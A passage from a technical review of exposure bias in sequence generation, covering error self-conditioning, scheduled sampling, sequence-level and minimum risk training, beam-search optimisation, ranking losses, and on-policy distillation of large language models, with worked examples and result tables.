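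Larger models were more accurate over long histories. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

A plausible reason is that a model trained to continue text has learned that text full of mistakes usually continues with more. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt similarly suspected that their translation systems had learned to write wrong pronouns after text that reads like machine output. If so, a model can predict text very well and still write poorly after making early mistakes.

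*Reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable with reasoning switched on, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning rewards these models for solving the task, which may weaken the habit of continuing whatever is on the page.
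- The models work through each turn afresh. The program removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Other results fit the second explanation. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers at once without it. Among leading models in 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning added up 432. If the steps were independent, 80 percent accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one uncorrected mistake every 9,750 steps.

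That is hard to reconcile with the idea that token-by-token generation must fail. The written reasoning is a long text that the model continues from its own output, without a reference text to guide it. Either the models made very few mistakes or they corrected most of them.

The task is artificial, and the inserted mistakes may differ from those a model would make. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests where a model acts as an agent, for example by shopping online.

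### Cleaning up speech

The clearest harm appears in work on sound. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, turned noisy recordings into sequences of tokens and trained models to predict the tokens of the clean speech. A speech recogniser then transcribed the results. The table gives the rate of word errors compared with the transcript of the clean recording, for three ways of turning sound into tokens:

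| Tokens | Reference prefix | Own output | Own output, after extra training | Model that never uses its own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

For EnCodec and DAC, the error rate doubled when the model no longer had the reference prefix. Five extra passes through the data at the end of training, without teacher forcing, removed most of the gap.

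The last column shows results for a model of similar size that predicts each token from the noisy recording alone. Before the extra training, this model did better with all three kinds of token than the model that also used its own output. Using earlier output therefore hurt more than it helped here, even though that output should be useful information.

EnCodec and DAC were affected most, probably because they describe each instant with four tokens that the model predicts in parallel. Della Libera and colleagues point out that this makes an error in at least one token more likely.

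But accumulated error explains only part of the gap. The reference prefix is clean speech, so it reveals part of the answer, much as the target tokens did in the tests of model editing. The comparison with the last column avoids this problem because neither model gets help from the reference.

### Searching a long text

*S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) studied a search system that finds several passages in a long text, one after another. To answer "Where was the apple before the bathroom?", for instance, the system needs three passages, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. One could train such a system on the correct earlier passages or on the ones it chose itself, which are sometimes wrong.

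Training on the correct passages worked better. In texts of about ten million tokens, a system trained on correct passages ranked a wrong passage above the right one in 4 percent of the examples, compared with 12 percent for a matched system trained on its own choices.

This comparison cannot show that exposure bias is small here, although Hu and Ji infer that it is. They counted errors at the first passage, where there are no earlier choices to go wrong. The comparison therefore shows that training on wrong choices adds noise.

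Their final results are better evidence, because the system trained on correct passages found all three in more than 95 percent of cases when it worked from its own choices. Even if a bad earlier choice caused every remaining failure, exposure bias would have lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points.

### Why the results differ

Length explains some of the differences. Over three steps with an error rate of 0.001, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.003 if the system repairs every mistake and still only 0.006 if it repairs none. The gap between these two cases can be much larger over 512 tokens, but length alone does not make errors grow, as the reasoning models show.

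The tasks also differ in how easily a model can recover from an error. A Wikipedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, so an odd sentence doesn't necessarily spoil the next one, whereas a running total has only one right value. In translation and speech enhancement, the input contains the information the model needs to recover, but the model has to rely on that input more than on its own previous output. The medical translation systems did this on medical texts but often didn't on other texts.

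Finally, the measures detect different kinds of harm. Suppose a model states the wrong birth year for someone and then an age that matches it. A rater judging only the quality of the writing would find nothing wrong, while a fact-checker would count two errors. In the speech experiments, when the EnCodec model lost the reference prefix, twice as many words were wrong, but an automatic rating of sound quality fell only from 3.17 to 3.15.

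## How do scheduled sampling and sequence-level training work, and do they help?

Scheduled sampling and sequence-level training expose a model to its own output during training, and in most experiments the model then generated somewhat better text. In translation the gain was often one to three BLEU points, though it is doubtful how much of that came from reducing exposure bias. These methods are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers developed them between about 2015 and 2022, largely on recurrent networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning.

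Scheduled sampling still trains the model to predict the next reference token, but changes the prefix. Sequence-level training instead has the model produce whole outputs and adjusts the model according to how good they are.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced part of the reference prefix with the model's own tokens. Training on one example goes like this:

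1. The model predicts the first token, and the program raises the probability of the reference's first token, as in teacher forcing.
2. The program flips a biased coin. With probability ε, it puts the reference token into the prefix. Otherwise it puts in a token that the model chose.
3. The model predicts the second token from this prefix. The target is still the reference's second token.
4. The program flips the coin again, and so on to the end of the reference.

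An untrained model's tokens are close to random, so ε starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. It can fall in a straight line, exponentially, or along this curve:

ε = k / (k + exp(i/k))

Here i measures training progress, and k sets how quickly ε falls. With k = 12 and i counting passes through the data, ε is 0.92 at the start, 0.62 after 24 passes and 0.37 after 36.

The method resembles DAgger without the expert, since nobody works out the right continuation for the prefix the model produced.

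On image captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won a captioning contest with it in 2015. Introducing the model's own tokens gradually mattered, because a model that used only its own tokens from the beginning scored 11.2. But inserting random words from the vocabulary instead still raised the score to 29.2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from noise making the model less dependent on the prefix, whether or not the noise resembles the model's own mistakes.

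In a second task, the model wrote out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Scheduled sampling raised its F1 score from 86.5 to 88.1. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the method helped by reducing exposure bias or just by reducing overfitting.

Their speech experiment is the most revealing one for the difference between scoring and generating. The model had to label each short slice of a recording with one of 180 speech states. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels:

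| Share of reference tokens in the prefix | Errors after reference prefixes | Errors after the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Falling from 90% to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Falling from 50% to 0% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Falling from 25% to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always 0% | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The model that did best with reference prefixes did worst when it had to use its own labels. The columns come from different recordings, so scores are comparable only within a column. Because the same label usually lasts for several slices, a model given a correct prefix can do well by mostly repeating the last label and making little use of the sound. This fails once the last label is wrong, so the models trained on their own labels had to use the recording.

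### The right word for a different prefix

Keeping the reference's next word as the target can teach the model mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the prefix is "I took a walk", the target is the reference's fifth word, "walk", so training teaches the model to write "I took a walk walk".

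The problem also arises without a shift in position. Suppose the reference is "We should comply with the rule" and the model has written "We should abide". The target for the next word is "with", although the right word after "abide" is "by".

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling's objective is itself flawed, so more data would not fix the problem. A model that matches the true distribution is optimal under teacher forcing but generally not under scheduled sampling.

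A two-word example shows why. Suppose half of all texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". The first word has no prefix, so the model learns it correctly. Now suppose training always feeds the model its own first word (ε = 0). When the model writes "New", the reference is still equally likely to be either city, so the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time. The model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, so in use, half of its outputs would be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

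For other values of ε, the probability of "York" after "New" becomes

ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0.5

With ε = 0.5 this is 0.75, so a quarter of the outputs would still be wrong. Huszár concludes that the method pushes a model to learn which words are common at each position while ignoring the words before them. Such a model recovers easily from its mistakes because its predictions don't depend on earlier words.

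How much this matters should depend on the task. If the input fixes the output, as when a source sentence names the city, the second word no longer depends on the first and the flaw does little harm. The speech labels are close to that case, which may be why training only on the model's own labels worked there. Captions leave the wording open. (The grammar task fits this account badly: a sentence nearly always has one correct structure, yet a model trained only on its own tokens often produced invalid ones.)

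Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling won the captioning contest because training stopped long before it reached the objective's optimum. He also suggested that the original problem could come from teacher forcing's objective, which penalizes a model heavily for giving a real text almost no probability but only lightly for spreading some probability over texts that nobody would write. A model too simple to match the data will therefore give probability to all the real texts and to some nonsense, so it will sometimes generate nonsense even without exposure bias.

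Scheduled sampling usually treats the sampled token as fixed and does not trace later errors back to it. According to the survey *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), later work found that the method could not distinguish local errors from errors that cause others. *Dynamic Oracle for Neural Machine Translation in Decoding Phase* (2017) reports no promising results from scheduled sampling in translation and proposes replacing the target word with one that suits the prefix.

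Scheduled sampling also makes training a transformer slower than it is with teacher forcing. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the program has to build the mixed prefix one token at a time. Bengio and colleagues lost little speed because they used recurrent networks, which already process tokens one at a time.

### Professor forcing and better prefixes

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, avoided the mismatched targets by never using a reference word as the target after a generated prefix. They ran a recurrent network both on reference prefixes and on its own output, and trained a second network to identify the mode from the first network's internal states. The first network learned to predict the reference text and to make its states so similar in both modes that the second network could not distinguish them.

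The states did become more alike, but the benefit for text was small. On Penn Treebank, a standard English collection, a model that predicted single characters improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and a model that predicted words did not improve at all. Training took three times as long. Bits per character is a score computed on reference prefixes, so even the improvement is weak evidence about generation. To evaluate generation, Lamb and colleagues relied on human ratings of samples in other tasks, such as handwriting, where the model had to continue far beyond the length of its training examples.

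Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, went back to mixing prefixes but chose the model's tokens more carefully. Their program runs a beam search of width three, forces every candidate to have as many words as the reference, and keeps the candidate with the highest BLEU score. The generated words in the prefix come from that candidate. The target is still the reference's next word, but it is more likely to fit the prefix because the candidate resembles the reference and has the same length.

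The recurrent Chinese–English system improved from 37.7 to 40.1 BLEU. Taking the model's most probable word at each step instead, as in ordinary scheduled sampling, gave 38.9. Random noise in the choice of words contributed about half a BLEU point.

To show that the gain came from reducing exposure bias, they compared the probabilities that the old and new systems gave to the reference words in 1,000 training sentences. The new system gave 65 percent of those words a higher probability. This is weak evidence, since any better translation model might do the same. Their training curves suggest that the gain may have come from delayed overfitting instead, because the original system began to overfit after seven passes through the data and the mixed prefixes postponed this.

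### Rewarding whole outputs with MIXER

Sequence-level training grades complete outputs, so it does not require a correct next word for each faulty prefix. It can also grade them with the metric that researchers will later report, such as BLEU. BLEU is hard to use in ordinary training because it does not change smoothly with the model's probabilities.

Ranzato and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. The model samples an output and receives a reward, which here is the output's similarity to the reference. Training then raises the probability of every token the model chose if the reward is higher than expected, and reduces it if the reward is lower.

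From a random start this fails, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words almost no sampled output deserves a reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore designed *MIXER*, which begins with teacher forcing and hands over gradually:

1. Train the model with teacher forcing alone.
2. Keep teacher forcing for most of each text, but let the model generate the last two or three tokens and train those with REINFORCE.
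3. After some passes through the data, extend the generated part by another two or three tokens.
4. Continue until the model generates the whole text.

With greedy decoding, MIXER raised the BLEU score for German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7 and for captions from 27.8 to 29.2. For headlines, it raised the ROUGE score, which measures how much of the reference's wording a summary contains, from 13.0 to 16.2. Scheduled sampling lowered the headline score from 13.0 to 12.2.

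The model improved on the measure used as its reward, but sometimes got worse on others. On headlines, training with ROUGE as the reward lowered the BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8, while training with BLEU raised it to 9.3. So a higher score on the rewarded measure is weak evidence that the text is better.

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) also found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule and other settings. One weakness is that MIXER gives every word in an output the same reward, including the good words in a bad sentence. The paper's captioning system instead completes each partial caption several times and uses the results to estimate how promising that partial caption was.

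### Minimum risk training

MIXER judges one sampled output at a time. *Minimum risk training*, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation, compares many outputs for the same source sentence. Let S be a set of sampled translations, and let Δ(y, y\*) be the loss of translation y compared with the reference y\*, for example its BLEU score with a minus sign. The program minimises the *risk*, the average loss weighted by the model's own preferences:

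risk = Σ Q(y | x) · Δ(y, y\*)

Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

Both sums run over S. The second formula rescales the probabilities so they add up to one over S, and α controls how strongly the more probable translations dominate.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates, whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the risk is

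0.3 × (−1.0) + 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.61

To lower the risk, the program changes each candidate's log-probability by an amount proportional to −Q · (Δ − risk), then rescales the probabilities. With α = 1 and a step size of 4, and assuming that the program can adjust each candidate separately, one update looks like this:

| Candidate | Loss | Old probability | Loss minus risk | Change | New probability |
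|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.30 | −0.39 | +0.47 | 0.46 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.20 | +0.31 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.50 | +0.11 | −0.22 | 0.39 |

The risk falls to −0.70, and the model now gives A, the best translation, a higher probability than C. C loses probability even though it is the second-best candidate, because it is worse than the weighted average.

Shen and colleagues sampled 100 translations per sentence, added the reference translation, and set α to 0.005. At that value, a translation 1,000 times as probable as another gets only 3.5 percent more weight, so the program also learns from unlikely samples.

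Across five Chinese–English test sets, the average BLEU score rose from 31.8 to 38.1. The gains were much smaller from English into French (29.9 to 31.3) and German (16.5 to 18.0). Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the Chinese data had four references per sentence and the others only one. Human judgments of the Chinese–English translations also favored the new system. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the new system's translation in 54 percent of cases and the old one's in 22 percent, and the other did so in 53 and 25 percent.

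Wang and Sennrich later used this method to reduce hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Training for the beam

Neither MIXER nor minimum risk training accounts for the decoder. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, penalise the model at the point where the beam drops the reference, as happened to "Er funktioniert" with a beam of two.

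Their model gives each partial output a raw score instead of a probability. The training program runs a beam search and checks at every step whether the reference's opening scores at least 1 point higher than the last candidate in the beam. If it does, nothing happens. If it doesn't, the penalty is

1 − score(reference opening) + score(last candidate in the beam)

If a system will use a beam of two, Wiseman and Rush train it with a beam of three, so that an opening that beats the third candidate is safely among the first two. Suppose the reference starts with "Er", and the scores after one word are 1.6 for "Das", 1.4 for "Es", 1.2 for "Der" and 1.0 for "Er". The last candidate in the beam is "Der", so the penalty is 1 − 1.0 + 1.2 = 1.2, and the program raises the score of "Er" and lowers that of "Der". It leaves "Das" alone because "Er" only has to stay in the beam at this stage. After the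 last word, the whole reference must beat the best wrong output by 1 point.

When the reference falls off the beam, the program records the penalty and resumes the search with the reference's opening as the only candidate. The model thus learns from wrong openings, but the program never has to determine which word should follow one.

The clearest results come from a task in which the model puts the shuffled words of a sentence back in order. These are BLEU scores on development data:

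| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam of 5 | Beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 26.1 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| Training beam of 2 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| Training beam of 6 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Training beam of 11 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 34.9 |

Models did best when decoded with roughly the beam width used in training. The model trained with the narrowest beam was the best at greedy decoding and gained almost nothing from a wider beam. The model trained with the widest beam was barely better at greedy decoding than the one trained with teacher forcing.

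In German–English translation, the method raised the score from 24.0 to 26.4 with a beam of five and from 22.5 to 23.8 with greedy decoding. Training with a beam of six was slower, processing about 1,460 tokens per second compared with 13,000 under teacher forcing. The model also needed teacher forcing first, because it learned nothing when the method was applied from a random start.

*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) compared several losses on the same system. Minimising the risk did slightly better than beam-search optimisation, and the best results came from combining a loss on whole outputs with the usual loss on single tokens.

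### Training the ranking itself

A model that generates several candidates should score the better ones higher, but the ordinary training objective does not ensure this. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used BART, a news summarisation model, to generate several summaries of each article, then compared the best and worst by ROUGE score, which averaged 54.0 and 33.5. BART gave the better summary a higher probability only 54.8 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

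This is also a discrimination test, but both texts come from the model. Good results on pairs made from human references don't show that a model can rank its own candidates.

BRIO trains this ranking directly. For each pair of candidates, with f as the length-normalised log-probability, the loss is

max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin)

The margin is larger for candidates that are further apart in the ranking. If the better summary scores −0.50, the worse one scores −0.45, and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.15. The loss reaches zero when the better summary scores 0.10 higher than the worse one. After training, the model ranked the better summary in a pair higher 79.6 percent of the time.

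With the ranking loss alone, however, the model could no longer write summaries. It could still choose well among BART's summaries, and its choices raised the ROUGE score on news articles from 44.3 to 47.3. The loss compares only finished texts and doesn't keep each next token probable, so a model can get better at ranking summaries while losing the ability to write them. DPO has a milder form of the same weakness because it also trains only the gap between two responses.

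Adding the usual token loss solved the problem, provided that the ranking loss had a large weight. The combined model wrote its own summaries and scored 47.8 at the best weight, 100, compared with 45.1 at 0.1 and 46.8 at 1,000. ROUGE was used both to rank the training candidates and to score the results, so these gains may look larger than a reader would find them.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, also train a model to assign higher likelihood to those of its own outputs that are more similar to the reference. This improved the quality of its candidates with every decoding method they tried and made the usual corrections to the decoder's scores unnecessary. The benefit showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. This approach addresses the cause of the problem with wide beams, because more search should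 help if a higher score means a better text.

### How large were the gains?

Different baselines make the results hard to compare across papers. Some papers ran several methods on the same data, with these BLEU scores:

| Translation system | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, recurrent, greedy | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 | – |
| German–English, recurrent, beam of 10 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 21.8 | – |
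| Chinese–English, recurrent | 37.7 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 40.1 |
| English–German, recurrent | 25.8 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| English–German, transformer | 27.3 | 28.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |

MIXER and scheduled sampling performed nearly equally, even though scheduled sampling's objective is flawed. In the first system, MIXER did better than scheduled sampling with greedy decoding but worse with a beam size of ten.

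The gains were smaller in the stronger English–German systems. Better teacher-forced models also caught up with older results. Zhang and colleagues quote a score of 37.9 for minimum risk training on the Chinese–English test sets, about the same as their own baseline. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation: A Review and Survey*, notes that reinforcement learning has trouble improving on strong recent systems, and that in one project the gain in BLEU did not show up in human evaluation. But Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reached a record score for Chinese–English with reinforcement learning, though they found the training unstable.

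### Does the reward matter?

One experiment cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning improves translation by rewarding better output. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every sampled token a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

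Choshen and colleagues argue that reward-based training mostly sharpens preferences the model already has. Training can reward only what the model samples, and the model mostly samples tokens that are already probable. Even when every output gets the same reward, a typical update makes the top tokens more probable. Rarer but larger updates in the other direction cancel this out on average. They call this sharpening the *peakiness effect*, and it resembles lowering the temperature.

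They also simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,000, starting from the probabilities of a real system. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 updates, the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates.

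In the real system, when the reference token was not ranked first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation suggests that reinforcement learning would hardly improve those cases. Minimum risk training had a similar problem in the simulation, though it caused less sharpening. Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training does not exactly maximise the expected reward, because it rescales probabilities within each sample.

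Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the experiment had left the model little to learn. They trained German–English systems further on talks. One system had already learned from these talks, and the other came from a different domain. With a beam of five, the BLEU scores were:

| Further training | Familiar domain | New domain |
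|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| Teacher forcing on the references | – | 29.4 |

In the new domain, training with a constant reward sharpened the model's preferences more than any other method but brought no improvement, so sharpening cannot explain the improvement of up to 6.7 points. Subtracting the average reward helped because training could then push the model away from bad translations as well as towards good ones. Sampling at a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks.

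The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. On familiar data, both found gains of about half a point or less. They conflict on the constant reward, which helped in one experiment but not the other, and on subtracting an average, which stopped Choshen and colleagues' system from learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's result for the new domain is strong evidence that rewards can teach a translation model something new. But teacher forcing on reference translations worked better when they were available, reaching 29.4 points.

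Training on sampled translations also made the systems less sensitive to beam width. Widening the beam from five to fifty lowered the original systems' scores by about a quarter of a point in both domains. After minimum risk training, it lowered them by 0.05 points in the familiar domain and not at all in the new one.

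## Does on-policy training of large language models close the gap?

On-policy training narrows the gap, and it helps most when a model breaks down over long outputs. But it takes a lot of compute, and training on another model's text can work about as well. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tuned the two kinds of training separately in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* and got nearly the same accuracy from both. Few studies directly measure the gap between scoring and generation.

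*On-policy* training uses text written by the model being trained. *Off-policy* training uses text from another source, such as a person or a stronger model. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher.

### How on-policy distillation works

Scheduled sampling had no suitable target once the model's prefix departed from the reference. After "We should abide", it still trained the model to write "with". On-policy distillation gets a better target from the teacher, much as DAgger gets corrections from an expert:

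1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete answer by sampling.
2. The teacher takes in the prompt and that answer, and computes its next-token distribution at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. A program compares the two models' distributions at each position.
4. The program adjusts the student to bring its distributions closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

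Suppose the student has written "We should abide" and gives "by" a probability of 0.6, "with" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The teacher's probabilities are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. The update raises the student's probability for "by" and lowers it for "with", although no reference text contains "We should abide".

The teacher only scores the student's output, which is much faster than generating it. In the training runs that Xie and colleagues timed, the student's generation and any actions it took in a simulated environment accounted for 86.5 to 96.0 percent of the time, while the teacher's scoring accounted for at most 2.6 percent.

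### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of distance between two distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It has two directions. With T(v) and S(v) as the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v,

forward KL = Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) · log [S(v) / T(v)]

Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. On-policy distillation normally minimises the reverse KL, added up over the positions of an answer y that the student has sampled for a prompt x:

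loss = average over x and y of Σ KL( S(· | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) ‖ T(· | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) )

The direction matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Here are two imperfect students completing "The film was", with made-up probabilities:

| | "great" | "excellent" | "them" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
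| Student B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Forward KL is lower for student A, which covers both good words but writes "The film was them" 30 percent of the time. Reverse KL is lower for student B, which neglects one good word but rarely writes a bad one. *MiniLLM* (2023), an early paper on the method, argues for reverse KL because forward KL pushes a small student to give too much probability to outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability.

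Ordinary *supervised fine-tuning* on the teacher's answers is teacher forcing on text the teacher wrote, and it amounts to minimising forward KL over whole answers. *KDRL* (2025) describes this equivalence and its on-policy counterpart. The direction of the KL and the source of the text are still separate choices, since a program can compute either KL on either model's text.

Comparing full distributions takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens requires 1.5 billion probabilities from each model. Many systems therefore use only the token that the student sampled and compute log [S / T] for it. In the "abide" example, this is −0.46 for "by" and 3.40 for "with". If we treat all other tokens as one token, the average over the student's choices is 0.84, which is the reverse KL.

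A single sample can be far from that average. If the teacher had given "with" a probability of one in a million, its value would have been 12.6. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute unstable training to such extreme values. Their method applies the usual update to a sampled token with probability T/S, or always if T is larger than S. With the original probabilities, it would accept "by" every time and "with" about 3 percent of the time. For rejected tokens, it uses forward KL on the teacher's most probable tokens. They also let the student continue from openings the teacher wrote. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 41.3 percent before training, 46.8 percent after ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.9 percent after their method.

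### From a small experiment to model releases

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment with a teacher and student of the same size. The teacher, a version of FLAN-T5 trained on school mathematics problems, solved 20.5 percent of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4 percent before distillation. Students distilled from this teacher did better than it did, and those that learned from their own answers did best.

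Alibaba's Qwen3 models made on-policy distillation popular in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from the same year, reproduced Qwen3's result that the method matches reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with much less computation. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* put it at roughly a tenth as much. The saving is plausible because the teacher model scores every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. But the comparison with reinforcement learning does not show that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

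In 2026 several developers used distillation to combine skills. They trained copies of one model as separate experts in mathematics, programming or other areas, then taught all these skills to a single student. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models made with on-policy distillation. For Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, the developers instead fine-tuned the student on text from the experts.

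### Compressed models that cannot finish an answer

The strongest case for on-policy training comes from models that score text well but fail when they generate it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, compressed four small models from 16 bits per weight to an average of 2.79 or 1.88. After simple rounding, the models could solve almost no mathematics or programming problems. Teacher-forced distillation from an uncompressed model restored much of their ability, but long answers still failed.

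After teacher-forced distillation, one of these models, Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits, reached the length limit on 95 percent of its answers to 200 competition mathematics problems, and 70 percent of its answers ended in a repeated phrase. The uncompressed model's figures were 27 and 12 percent. On-policy training lowered the compressed model's figures to 53 and 17 percent and raised its accuracy on the full set of 500 problems from 10.4 to 24.2 percent. The uncompressed model's accuracy was 27.2 percent.

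More training of the old kind did not have the same effect. Chen and colleagues gave two copies of each model the same number of further training steps, one with teacher forcing and one on-policy. These are the accuracies on the competition problems:

| Model | Before | More teacher forcing | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2.79 bits | 10.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.88 bits | 2.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
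| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.79 bits | 20.6% | 23.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.88 bits | 8.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

On-policy training also did better in every comparison on three other tests of mathematics and programming. But part of its lead may have other causes. The on-policy copies also received rewards for correct answers, and both copies had the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Xie and colleagues found that off-policy methods worked best with learning rates about five times as high as those for on-policy methods, so a shared rate may have put teacher forcing at a disadvantage. However, when Chen and colleagues extended the teacher-forced mathematics training to two and three times its length, they saw essentially no further gain.

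The on-policy stage used little compute because it was short. For Qwen3-4B at 1.88 bits, it took 57 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour), after 820 GPU-hours of teacher-forced distillation. Each on-policy step took more compute than a teacher-forced step, about 0.22 GPU-hours compared with 0.13, even though it used at most 64 answers instead of 768 texts.

### When the teacher continues from a bad prefix

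On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher gives good guidance after any prefix the student writes, but the student may write prefixes that the teacher would never have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem *reversed exposure bias*.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They observe that the student is consistently more confident than the teacher in the tokens of the student's own text. This must be true on average for any two different models, because the average difference in log-probability is the reverse KL, which cannot be negative. They also find that the teacher's predictions on the student's text and on the teacher's own text grow further apart as the texts get longer, but this could be simply because the texts themselves differ more as they continue.

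A more direct test is to let the teacher finish what the student has begun. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, cut off student answers to competition mathematics problems at various points and counted how often the teacher still reached the right result. They then trained the teachers to continue from such prefixes, rewarding them for correct final answers, and repeated the test:

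| Share of the student's answer kept | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

A student that continues from its own prefix produces an ordinary answer, so its accuracy is the same wherever the prefix is cut. This baseline is 12.5 percent for the student of Qwen3-4B and 29.6 percent for the student of the DeepSeek model. When the prefix was cut near the end of an answer, the unadapted teachers were only 10 and 7 points more accurate than their students.

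Adapted teachers produced better students. The student improved from 12.5 to 31.5 percent with the original Qwen3-4B as teacher, and to 35.3 percent with the adapted one. The DeepSeek student barely improved with the original teacher, from 29.6 to 30.2 percent, but reached 33.2 percent with the adapted one. Giving the teachers extra training on complete problems, without student prefixes, also helped, but less. Their students scored 32.0 and 32.4 percent.

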